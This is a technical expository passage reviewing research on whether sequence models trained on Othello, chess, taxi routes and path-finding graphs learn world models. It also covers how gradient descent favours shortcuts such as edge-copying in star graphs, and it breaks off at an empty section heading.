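In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, now called OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only the names of the squares played, never the board. Its predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time.

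The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the colour of each square from the network's internal vectors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives the error rates of the original nonlinear probes as 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one. Linear probes did much worse until 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes trained this way were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

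Both teams also changed the internal vectors to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. So OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, as a world model must in the sense used here.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven other language models on the same games. After training on all the random games, the models gave an illegal move as their top-ranked next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2%, far above the 0.2% or less expected if each move had the single-move error rate.

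Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, measured the distance from the floor directly. If $P$ is the true distribution of the next move, $Q$ the network's and $U$ a uniform guess among all 65 possible moves (including a pass), their score is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)}.$$

A perfect predictor scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The networks scored between 0.983 and 0.997. The one trained only on ordinary Othello scored 0.995, which means a reducible loss of about 0.009 nats in a position with ten legal moves. The paper defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state, and also tests whether the network uses that representation.

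Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one version, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The internal directions that represented the board in one game could also be used to change the network's moves in the other. Another version kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The network learned the same board under both sets of names. The directions for the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

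When an opening is possible under two sets of rules that lead to different boards, the network has to estimate how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Disabling them reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Because these components matter mainly in a small minority of cases, an average over all moves reveals little about what they do.

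A third version removes trapped discs from the board and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. Its random games usually soon break the rules of ordinary Othello. Of 20 million training games, about 19,500 would still be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. On longer sequences that were legal in both, the probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but this version's board with only 67%, although they recovered this version's board well in its own typical games. So the network tracked a board accurately where doing so lowered the loss, but poorly where it almost never would.

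*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how well OthelloGPT follows the rules over a whole game. The probability the model gave to illegal moves was low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The model's reducible loss at that move must therefore be at least 0.074 nats.

Cao and colleagues also gave the network games containing illegal moves. Linear probes could tell these moves from legal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and playing on the opponent's turn. A detector that needed no labelled examples worked less well. It scored each move using how far the network's vector shifted between consecutive moves before and after it. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of several methods for separating the vector into simpler features.

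Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so a low loss doesn't determine how a network responds to them. The results are also correlational. They show that the network's vectors contain information about legality, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

### Many local rules and a decodable board

In a 2024 post, Jennifer Lin and others described OthelloGPT as a "bag of heuristics". They found that many of its neurons follow simple rules about a few squares. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.

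Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, counting from zero, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. For example, a neuron might respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move. When they replaced well-explained neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons made its predictions much worse.

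These findings are compatible with a decodable board because the rules use and update the model's representation of the board. Some neurons update a few squares after each move, and others use a few squares to compute whether a move is legal. A probe measures the combined result of all the updates, so it can recover the board no matter how many rules produced it. An ordinary Othello program also tracks the whole board while checking one line of discs at a time.

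The rules together have to cover every case. The A4 rule is only approximately right, because it doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Suppose both belong to the opponent, D4 is empty, and A4 was legal because it trapped discs on a diagonal. Nothing in the row should change colour, but the rule marks all three squares as the player's own. Other neurons have to correct this error. If they do so in common positions but not in all the rare ones, probes will be very accurate on average, but the network will still make occasional mistakes.

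The rules that researchers have found so far aren't the whole mechanism either. Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons have the specific effect that the rules predict, but in most positions other parts of the network keep the probability from falling that far.

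### Why networks store squares they don't need yet

In any Othello position, the colour of some discs has no effect on which moves are legal next. A transformer can predict the next move perfectly without representing those colours. Similarly, it could predict the C in ACA and BCB without distinguishing the first letters. Probes find the colours anyway. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains this by tracing where the training signal comes from.

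Consider the network's vector at one position and one layer. Rofin and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss divides exactly into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through that vector.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from the loss on later tokens. Attention at later positions reads the vector, so training can adjust it to make those later predictions better.
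- The *shared* part doesn't pass through the vector at all. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that it learns because it is useful at one position tends to appear at others too.

Rofin and colleagues first blocked the gradients from later positions in artificial tasks. In one task, each sequence starts with ten random tokens, and the rest depends on which token most often followed an A among those ten. The network cannot predict the random tokens better than chance, but it has to note which of them follow an A in order to predict the later tokens. With the gradients blocked, attention could still read the earlier vectors, but training could no longer adjust those vectors to improve later predictions. The networks then failed to learn the task.

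In a simpler task, the network had to track the most common token so far. Probes recovered this information least reliably when the researchers removed both the pre-cached part and the shared part, and restoring either one made recovery more reliable.

Cutting the gradients from later positions also raised the loss of small language models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well as before, so the models must have lost something other than simple syntax.

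Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on about five million random Othello games. They classed a disc as useful if changing its colour would change the legal next moves. Probes recovered useful discs better than useless ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the gradient had moved the board representation towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units.

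| Part of the gradient | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part made no detectable contribution to representing the discs that don't affect the next move, so a network trained on that part alone would presumably represent them poorly or not at all. Most of the contribution came from the shared part, with a smaller amount from later moves. These figures come from a single training run and cover only 16 central squares.

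This helps explain why trained transformers store more than optimal prediction requires. It also suggests that the board representation will be least reliable for discs that rarely affect a move.

### Accurate turns and an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a model to recover a world in terms of the model's behaviour. The paper assumes that the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers this world if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the valid continuations. In the experiments, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

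They prove that a model meets this definition if and only if it correctly predicts which next tokens are possible after every valid sequence. Being right after almost every sequence isn't enough. For example, suppose Connect-4 had seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players could drop a disc into any column that wasn't full. A model that always gave each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of the earlier moves, would predict a valid move in more than 99% of states.

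Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state should have the same valid continuations, and two that lead to different states should not. They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and one on random routes.

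| Result | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Treats sequences to the same state alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Finds continuations that tell two states apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
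| Completes a valid route, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the researchers added detours by randomly replacing some of the network's turns with other valid ones. Without detours, all three networks completed at least 96% of routes.

The loss of the network trained on shortest routes was probably close to its floor. An origin and a destination almost completely determine the shortest route, and the network found it for 97% of new pairs. At about 40 tokens per route, it made a wrong turn less than once in 1,000 steps. But a shortest route never includes a detour, so this network's training loss hardly depended on what it would do after one. The network trained on random routes had seen many detours and coped with them much better.

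Even that network treated sequences that led to the same state alike only half the time, and unfamiliar routes are a less convincing explanation for its failures. But the test is strict, because a pair of sequences fails if the network accepts any one of 30 sampled continuations after one sequence but not after the other. A probability slightly above 1% after one sequence and slightly below 1% after the other is enough to fail the pair. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the network passed every time.

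Reconstructing the network's street map gives stronger evidence. Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes with the network and tried to draw a map that fitted them. The map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random errors to real routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so isolated errors don't fully explain the distortions in the network's map.

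Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks from the original study. The network trained on random games treated move sequences that led to the same board alike 98% of the time. The network trained on championship games almost never did, and it completed only 5% of games legally when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves.

The two networks were also trained on different amounts of data, about 140,000 championship games for one and 20 million random games for the other. Yuan and Søgaard's results help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the type of game. With 20,000 training games of each kind, their models made illegal moves 5% to 20% of the time on championship games and 24% to 42% on random ones. Championship games are therefore easier to continue legally, perhaps because they resemble each other more, and a network may need to know less about the board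 to continue them.

### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training objectives, and played against them. Their strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

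None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. The table shows how often different opponents made two of these networks play an illegal move. Both were trained with the ordinary next-token objective, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

| Opponent's moves | Random games | Human games | Human games, after 60 random opening moves |
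|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own preferred legal moves | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Random legal moves | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Moves chosen to cause an illegal reply | 97% | 39% | 86% |

A network can be highly accurate on single moves and still fail often over whole games. If 0.25% of its moves are illegal, it will make at least one illegal move in about 17% of games where it plays 75 moves.

The network trained on human games looked fairly reliable until it started from unfamiliar positions. The one trained on random games failed against the strongest opponent, even though any legal game of up to 150 moves could have appeared in its training data. Each particular game is so unlikely that a mistake in it adds almost nothing to the average loss. Some other failures were simply due to length, since many networks became unreliable as soon as a game went past the 150-move limit of the training games.

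Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that a probe recovers and the network's choice of move. Against most of the networks trained only to predict the next token, picking moves to confuse the probe was less effective at causing illegal moves than playing at random. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe recovered.

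This seems to contradict the Othello results, where changing the represented board changed the moves. One possible reason is that the chess probes read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move. In OthelloGPT, the neurons that turn the board into legal moves are mostly in earlier layers. The board may still be readable in the last layer but no longer affect the output, even if the network used it earlier.

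These studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found:

| Study | Closeness to the floor | What counts as a world model | Sequences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Loss compared with the exact optimum | A belief state that a linear function can recover | All sequences of up to ten tokens |
| Chawla and colleagues | Scores of 0.983 to 0.997, where 1 is the floor | A representation sufficient to reconstruct the board | Typical games, and rare ones legal under two sets of rules |
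| Vafa and colleagues | Nearly all preferred turns valid | Accepting exactly the valid continuations | Random routes and detours |
| Balogh and Jelasity | Up to 99.98% of moves legal | Never choosing an illegal move after a legal sequence | Legal games chosen to cause errors |

When a network is trained on games played by people, we know the rules but not the lowest achievable loss, because nobody knows the probabilities with which people choose their moves. So we can't use a legal-move rate of 99.98% on such games to determine how much reducible loss remains.

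### What a network carries over to new tasks

A stricter test is whether a network uses the true state when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so its typical error was under 1% of the spread in the positions.

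They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predicted forces. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input recovered the correct law.

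But a network could predict these orbits without calculating any forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet follows an ellipse, which the network could simply extend. A planet's mass also has very little effect on its orbit, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Even a perfect predictor of these positions might therefore lack something the new task requires.

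The same study avoided this problem in its test of Othello networks. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on a small number of examples. If a network learns the labels from the board position, it should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had given the network no advantage. However, the trained networks' top-ranked moves were legal only about 90% of the time, so their loss was probably further from the floor than OthelloGPT's.

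The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Another type of network, trained to output the whole board, often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that networks represent a disc better when it affects the next move.

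## How gradient descent settles on shortcuts

Many different networks can have the same loss, and the course of training determines which one results. At each step, gradient descent makes the small change that lowers the current loss fastest, so networks tend to learn rules that immediately help on many tokens first. Once a network has learned such a rule, the tokens the rule predicts add little to the gradient, and the network has to learn everything else from the remaining tokens.

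### A path-finding task with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which this goes badly wrong. Each problem is a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length leading from a start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start node and the goal, which is the node at the end of one branch. The network must write the path from the start to the goal. The nodes are labelled with random numbers that differ from graph to graph, so memorising paths doesn't help.

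Suppose the branches are 17 → 4 → 62 → 9 and 17 → 30 → 8 → 51, and the goal is 51. An easy method is to work backwards. The only edge into 51 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 30, which is next to the start. The answer is 17, 30, 8, 51.

During training, however, the network sees the true earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one. That makes another method available:

| Node to predict | How the network can find it without using the goal | Loss |
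|---|---|---|
| 17 | The prompt names it as the start | 0 |
| 30 | It can't, so it guesses between 4 and 30 | ln 2 |
| 8 | It copies the other end of the edge from 30 | 0 |
| 51 | It copies the other end of the edge from 8 | 0 |

Every node on the path except the start has exactly one onward edge, so a network that copies the next edge never has to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

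Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs with $d$ branches, the networks wrote the correct path about $1/d$ of the time, as if they had picked a branch at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan chose a random first step for them on graphs with up to ten branches, the networks followed that branch to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Hu and colleagues trained forward-only transformers on eight million graphs, and those also got at most $1/d$ of the paths right, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

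### What the failure costs

The prompt determines the whole path, so the floor on the path's tokens is zero and all the loss on them is reducible. A network that gives each branch a probability of $1/d$ and copies edges perfectly after that loses $\ln d$ nats on one token and nothing on the others. If the path has $l$ nodes, including the start, its average loss is

$$\frac{\ln d}{l}.$$

Copying edges leaves a loss of 0.32 nats per path token with five branches and paths of five nodes, and 0.035 with two branches and paths of 20 nodes. Guessing at random among the 100 possible labels would give a loss of ln 100, or 4.61 nats per token, so copying edges removes 93% of that loss in the first case and over 99% in the second. On the longer paths, the network predicts 97.5% of tokens correctly when given the true earlier nodes, but it gets only half of the paths right.

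If the loss also covered the prompt, as it does in ordinary pretraining, never planning would add even less loss per token. A graph with two branches of this length has 38 edges. At three tokens per edge, the whole text is about 140 tokens long, so never planning would add only 0.005 nats per token.

The information threshold from earlier applies exactly here if the summary $S$ is everything in the context except the goal. Knowing the goal can reduce the loss by $\ln d$ nats at the first step and not at all afterwards, so a network must use the goal to get a loss below $(\ln d)/l$, but can reach any higher loss while ignoring it completely.

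The calculation assumes that the network spreads its probability evenly over the branches. A network that has memorised its training graphs may be confidently wrong about new ones, which raises its loss on them. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) found that the loss on new graphs diverged from the training loss in this way in many runs. In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) removed the problem by generating new graphs throughout training, but ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

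### Why the first step is hard to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether copying edges distracts the network from an easy first step by training GPT-2 large, a pretrained model, to predict only that step. They also trained it to write the path backwards, and to predict every node without seeing the earlier ones. The table gives the model's accuracy on new graphs.

| Branches, nodes per path | Random choice of branch | Ordinary training | First step only | Earlier nodes hidden | Path written backwards |
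|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2, 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5, 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10, 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20, 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The first step is just as hard by itself. The rest of the path could have helped the model learn to trace branches, but once it can copy edges, those tokens no longer help it learn to plan. When the earlier nodes are hidden, copying doesn't work, and the model often learns the whole task. In one such run, it became accurate on the later nodes of the path first, as we would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal.

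Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the difficulty by counting combinations. The network has to chain several look-ups to find the first step. With ten candidate operations for each of four look-ups, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only the correct one would predict better than chance. A network with three correct look-ups and one wrong one ends up at an arbitrary node, so its loss is no lower than if all four were wrong. They present this as a conceptual argument rather than a formal proof.

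Hu and colleagues prove a related result by turning a parity problem into a star graph. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. In the graph, nodes 1 and −1 are next to the start, nodes 2 and −2 come after them, and so on. If the first bit is 0, node 1 connects to node 2 and node −1 to node −2. If the first bit is 1, node 1 connects to node −2 and node −1 to node 2. Each further bit sets the connections one level further out in the same way. A path that begins at node 1 changes sign at every 1 in the string, so it reaches the positive endpoint only if the number of 1s is even. For the string 101, the path runs 1, −2, −3, 4.

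The correct first step towards the positive endpoint is therefore node 1 if the parity is even and node −1 if it is odd. Any method that always finds the first step can also compute parity. A network that has learned the copying rule perfectly has only this step left to learn, so learning it is at least as hard as learning parity.

Parity is hard to learn with gradient-based training. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so on random strings a rule that ignores one bit is right only half the time. Researchers have conjectured that the data and computation needed grow exponentially with the number of bits.

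The theorem explains less about short branches. A path of five nodes corresponds to a string of three bits, and there are only eight such strings. The 2025 experiments gave little support to Frydenlund's earlier suspicion that the difficulty came from the answer's sensitivity to a single token, the goal. The order of the edges causes part of the difficulty. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so it needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. When each branch's edges appeared in order, with other branches' edges mixed in between, models could learn the task with ordinary training.

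### Changing the objective

Hu and colleagues solved the task by adding a second prediction. Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence and another that reads the end backwards. The network uses both encoders' outputs to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. When it generates a path, the backward encoder receives an empty input.

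This network learned all three kinds of graph that Hu and colleagues tested, including the one with two branches and paths of 20 nodes. Its accuracy fell back to chance when they removed either the backward encoder or the prediction of the preceding token. A probe could read every future node of the path from the network's hidden state, and information about the last nodes appeared earliest in training.

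Teoh and colleagues train networks to predict their own next hidden vector. They tested this method on a harder version of the task, with 200,000 fixed training graphs and 100 possible labels. It solved nearly all graphs with up to seven branches and seven nodes per path, while the Belief State Transformer began to fail at that size.

Both methods still train a transformer with gradient descent, so the architecture can represent a solution and gradient descent can find one. The usual failure therefore depends on what the loss rewards during training.

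### Short contexts before longer ones

Natural text has many statistical rules that, like copying edges, are easy to learn and remove much of the loss. An *n-gram* model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting what followed those words in a corpus. With $n = 1$, it uses only how common each word is.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the predictions of neural networks with those of n-gram models throughout training. The comparison used 1,418 saved models, spanning three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and about 78,000 words in sentences that the models had not trained on. Early in training, the networks' log probabilities correlated most closely with word frequency. The correlation with two-word sequences peaked next, followed by three-word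 sequences, and so on.

As the networks moved towards longer n-grams, their correlation with the shorter ones fell. It fell further in larger models, which suggests that small models rely on short contexts for longer. This progression hardly depended on the random seed or the architecture. Transformers, Mamba networks and a modern recurrent network were all trained on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards their log probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another.

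Three simple measures accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. This doesn't mean that the networks count n-grams, because any good predictor's probabilities will correlate with those of a good n-gram model. Two sets of predictions can also correlate strongly and still have quite different losses. The test used single sentences, where distant context can't matter, but the learning times that Wang and colleagues measured over longer contexts follow the same order.

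Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied a case where the stages are easier to see. Each sequence came from its own randomly chosen n-gram process, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. When the next token depended on the three before it, the loss fell in steps. It plateaued near the losses of the best predictors that use zero, one and two preceding tokens, in that order, then approached the loss of the predictor that uses all three.

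### When loss supplies no gradient

Varre and colleagues also explain these plateaus, and their explanation shows when the remaining loss can guide training. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(Q(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla\log Q(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the network's. The difference $Q-P$ is the network's error on each token, and $\nabla \log Q$ is how the network's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters.

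Suppose the network uses only a summary $S$ of the context, such as the last two tokens, and uses it perfectly, so that $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid S)$. Its reducible loss is then $I(Y;X\mid S)$, which may be large. Suppose also that the response $\nabla \log Q$ depends only on $S$. Among contexts with the same summary, the errors average to zero, because the true probabilities average to $P(y \mid S)$. The response is the same in all those contexts, so their contributions cancel and the gradient is zero. Varre and colleagues state this for a summary made of the most recent tokens, but the same argument works for any summary.

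Take the earlier example of two equally common contexts in which a token has probability 0.9 and 0.1, and a network that gives it 0.5 in both. Imagine a small change to one parameter that raises the token's log-odds at rate $a$ in the first context and $b$ in the other. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\tfrac12(0.5-0.9)\,a+\tfrac12(0.5-0.1)\,b = -0.2\,(a-b).$$

If the change affects both contexts equally, the loss stays the same to first order, even though 0.368 nats of it are reducible. If $a$ is even slightly larger than $b$, the gradient pushes the model towards telling the contexts apart.

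The remaining loss produces a gradient only if a small change in the parameters would make the predictions depend on the missing information in a way that correlates with the error. If few examples require that information, they contribute little to the gradient, just as they contribute little to the average loss.

This fits the star graph well. A network that guesses among the $d$ branches has a loss of $\ln d$ at the first step. A partly correct chain of look-ups doesn't make the right branch more likely, so small improvements to the chain don't reduce this loss. For many useful distinctions in text, partial progress does reduce the loss. For example, a network that uses only some of the clues to a story's murderer can predict the name a little better than one that uses none.

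Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes in a simplified two-layer transformer, but only in the limit of very long sequences and very large parameters. In their experiments, the gradient on the plateaus was small but not zero, and training eventually moved past them.

### Shallow computation of a step-by-step process

A network can also avoid the step-by-step computation that produced its data. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state after reading each symbol. A two-state automaton can track parity by switching state at every 1. Simulating it one step at a time over 1,024 symbols takes 1,024 updates in a row, many more than a transformer has layers.

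In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than there are symbols in the input. Each symbol acts as a function that turns one state into another. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. For many automata, including the one for parity, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the input.

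Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they skip the sequential steps, but such solutions can still compute the correct state every time. Here, they count as shortcuts only if they stop tracking the state outside the training distribution. Suppose a network computes parity by counting the 1s and has learned from examples which counts are even. If its training strings never contained more than 40 1s, its training loss doesn't depend on what it outputs for a string with 41. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on automata were brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

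Tracing a branch of a star graph has the same structure, and Frydenlund showed that the number of layers a transformer needs to do it grows only logarithmically with the branch's length. A lack of layers therefore doesn't explain the failures on short branches.

Teoh and colleagues tested whether their objective, which makes hidden vectors update much as an automaton's state does, helps a network track the state more consistently. They used random taxi routes through Manhattan, the same data on which Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed an impossible street map.

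| Result | Next-token training | With next-vector prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is valid | 100% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Continues routes to the same place identically | 65% | 71% |
| Completes a valid route, 75% of turns replaced | 85% | 95% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the hidden vectors | 160 | 53 |

The added objective made the network more consistent and much more compact, but the map reconstructed from it still contained errors. A third network, trained to predict several tokens ahead, handled detours equally well but was no more consistent than the ordinary network. So handling detours does not show that a network represents each intersection in a single way.

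### Data that help a network past the shortcut

Frydenlund also made the star-graph task learnable with small changes to the data, and mostly kept the ordinary next-token objective. One change was to hide or replace some earlier path nodes during training, which makes copying unreliable. Others were to mix paths of different lengths, use a random node on the path as the goal, or train on trees instead of single branches.

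When the data mix lengths or goals, copying edges still works for every node after the first step, so the benefit can't come mainly from removing the shortcut. Frydenlund attributes it to the easier versions of the same problem that these data contain. If the goal is two steps from the start, the network needs only one backward look-up to find the first step. Once it has learned this, a goal three steps away requires one more look-up. Each stage brings the network close enough to solving the next for the remaining loss to supply a gradient.

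Hu and colleagues had also tried random goals along the path, and their network failed. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment in a similar setting, three of 20 runs succeeded. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a task. But none of Frydenlund's changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five branches and the longest paths had only 15 nodes.

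More training alone has not been enough. Networks sometimes show delayed generalisation, or *grokking*, in which they fit their training data early but do well on new examples only much later. To check for this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, and the models still chose branches at random. Larger models did no better under ordinary training, but size may matter when the earlier nodes are hidden and the model can't copy them. In that setting, GPT-2 large solved 99% of graphs with five branches, while a small transformer solved none. GPT-2 large had also been pretrained on text, so its size may not be the only reason.

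### Learning a map after learning the edges

A different version of the star-graph task does show delayed learning of a better solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used one enormous graph instead of a new graph for each problem. The network memorised the edges during training, so the prompt contained only the goal. It was also trained to find the first step for 75% of the branches and tested on the rest.

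Transformers and Mamba networks succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy on the new branches. The earlier argument implies they should have failed, because they had to chain as many as ten look-ups and received no training on the intermediate steps.

The networks succeeded because they gave nodes on the same branch similar vectors, even when no edge joined them. They could have given every node an unrelated vector and kept a separate table of which nodes are connected. With similar vectors, a network can find the first step in a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the start whose vector is most like the goal's. When the researchers froze the nodes' vectors, the networks could no longer learn the task.

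In the original task, the labels have different neighbours in every graph, so training can't arrange their vectors in advance. This may be why the same kind of network fails there.

The arrangement by branch also appeared when the networks trained only on individual edges, with no path-finding. A table of edges would have fitted those data equally well and was easier to find. On a tiny graph, gradient descent could form the table in two steps, while the arrangement by branch took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found the arrangement in networks that had enough capacity for the table and no penalty on large parameters. In a simpler two-layer model, they traced it to a tendency of cross-entropy training to emphasise a graph's large-scale structure, but they leave open what causes it in transformers.

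This is good evidence that gradient descent doesn't always stay with the first rule that fits. But it comes from artificial graphs, and on the large ones the networks had to be given every edge in both directions.

### From puzzles to ordinary text

It is unclear how often text contains anything like the star graph's first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories do, because an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it. They did not test this, and Frydenlund argues that more complex tasks will usually contain the easier sub-problems that the star graph lacks. In three-digit addition, the leading digit can depend on carries from the digits after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned this task more slowly with ordinary training than when the earlier digits of the answer were hidden during training.

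The training objective can still make a large difference on planning problems. In Countdown, a network has to combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Teoh and colleagues found that a network with ordinary next-token training solved 33% of the problems, and that adding next-vector prediction raised this to between 55% and 59%. The ordinary network made most of its arithmetic errors in the last equation, where it often wrote a false sum to reach the target because its earlier steps had made a correct solution impossible.

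The effect on general text was much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The best version of their method averaged 59.2% on eight standard tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, and the gains were uneven across tests. That version's next-token loss on the web pages was about 0.03 nats per token higher than with ordinary training.

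## Comparing language models at equal loss

In Teoh and colleagues' experiment on web pages, the model with the higher next-token loss scored slightly higher on standard tests. Equal loss does not guarantee that two models compute the same thing, because networks can reach identical predictions through different computations. But gradient descent might produce similar networks at each level of loss, even when developers train them differently, in which case loss would be a good guide to ability in practice.

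### Loss thresholds for abilities

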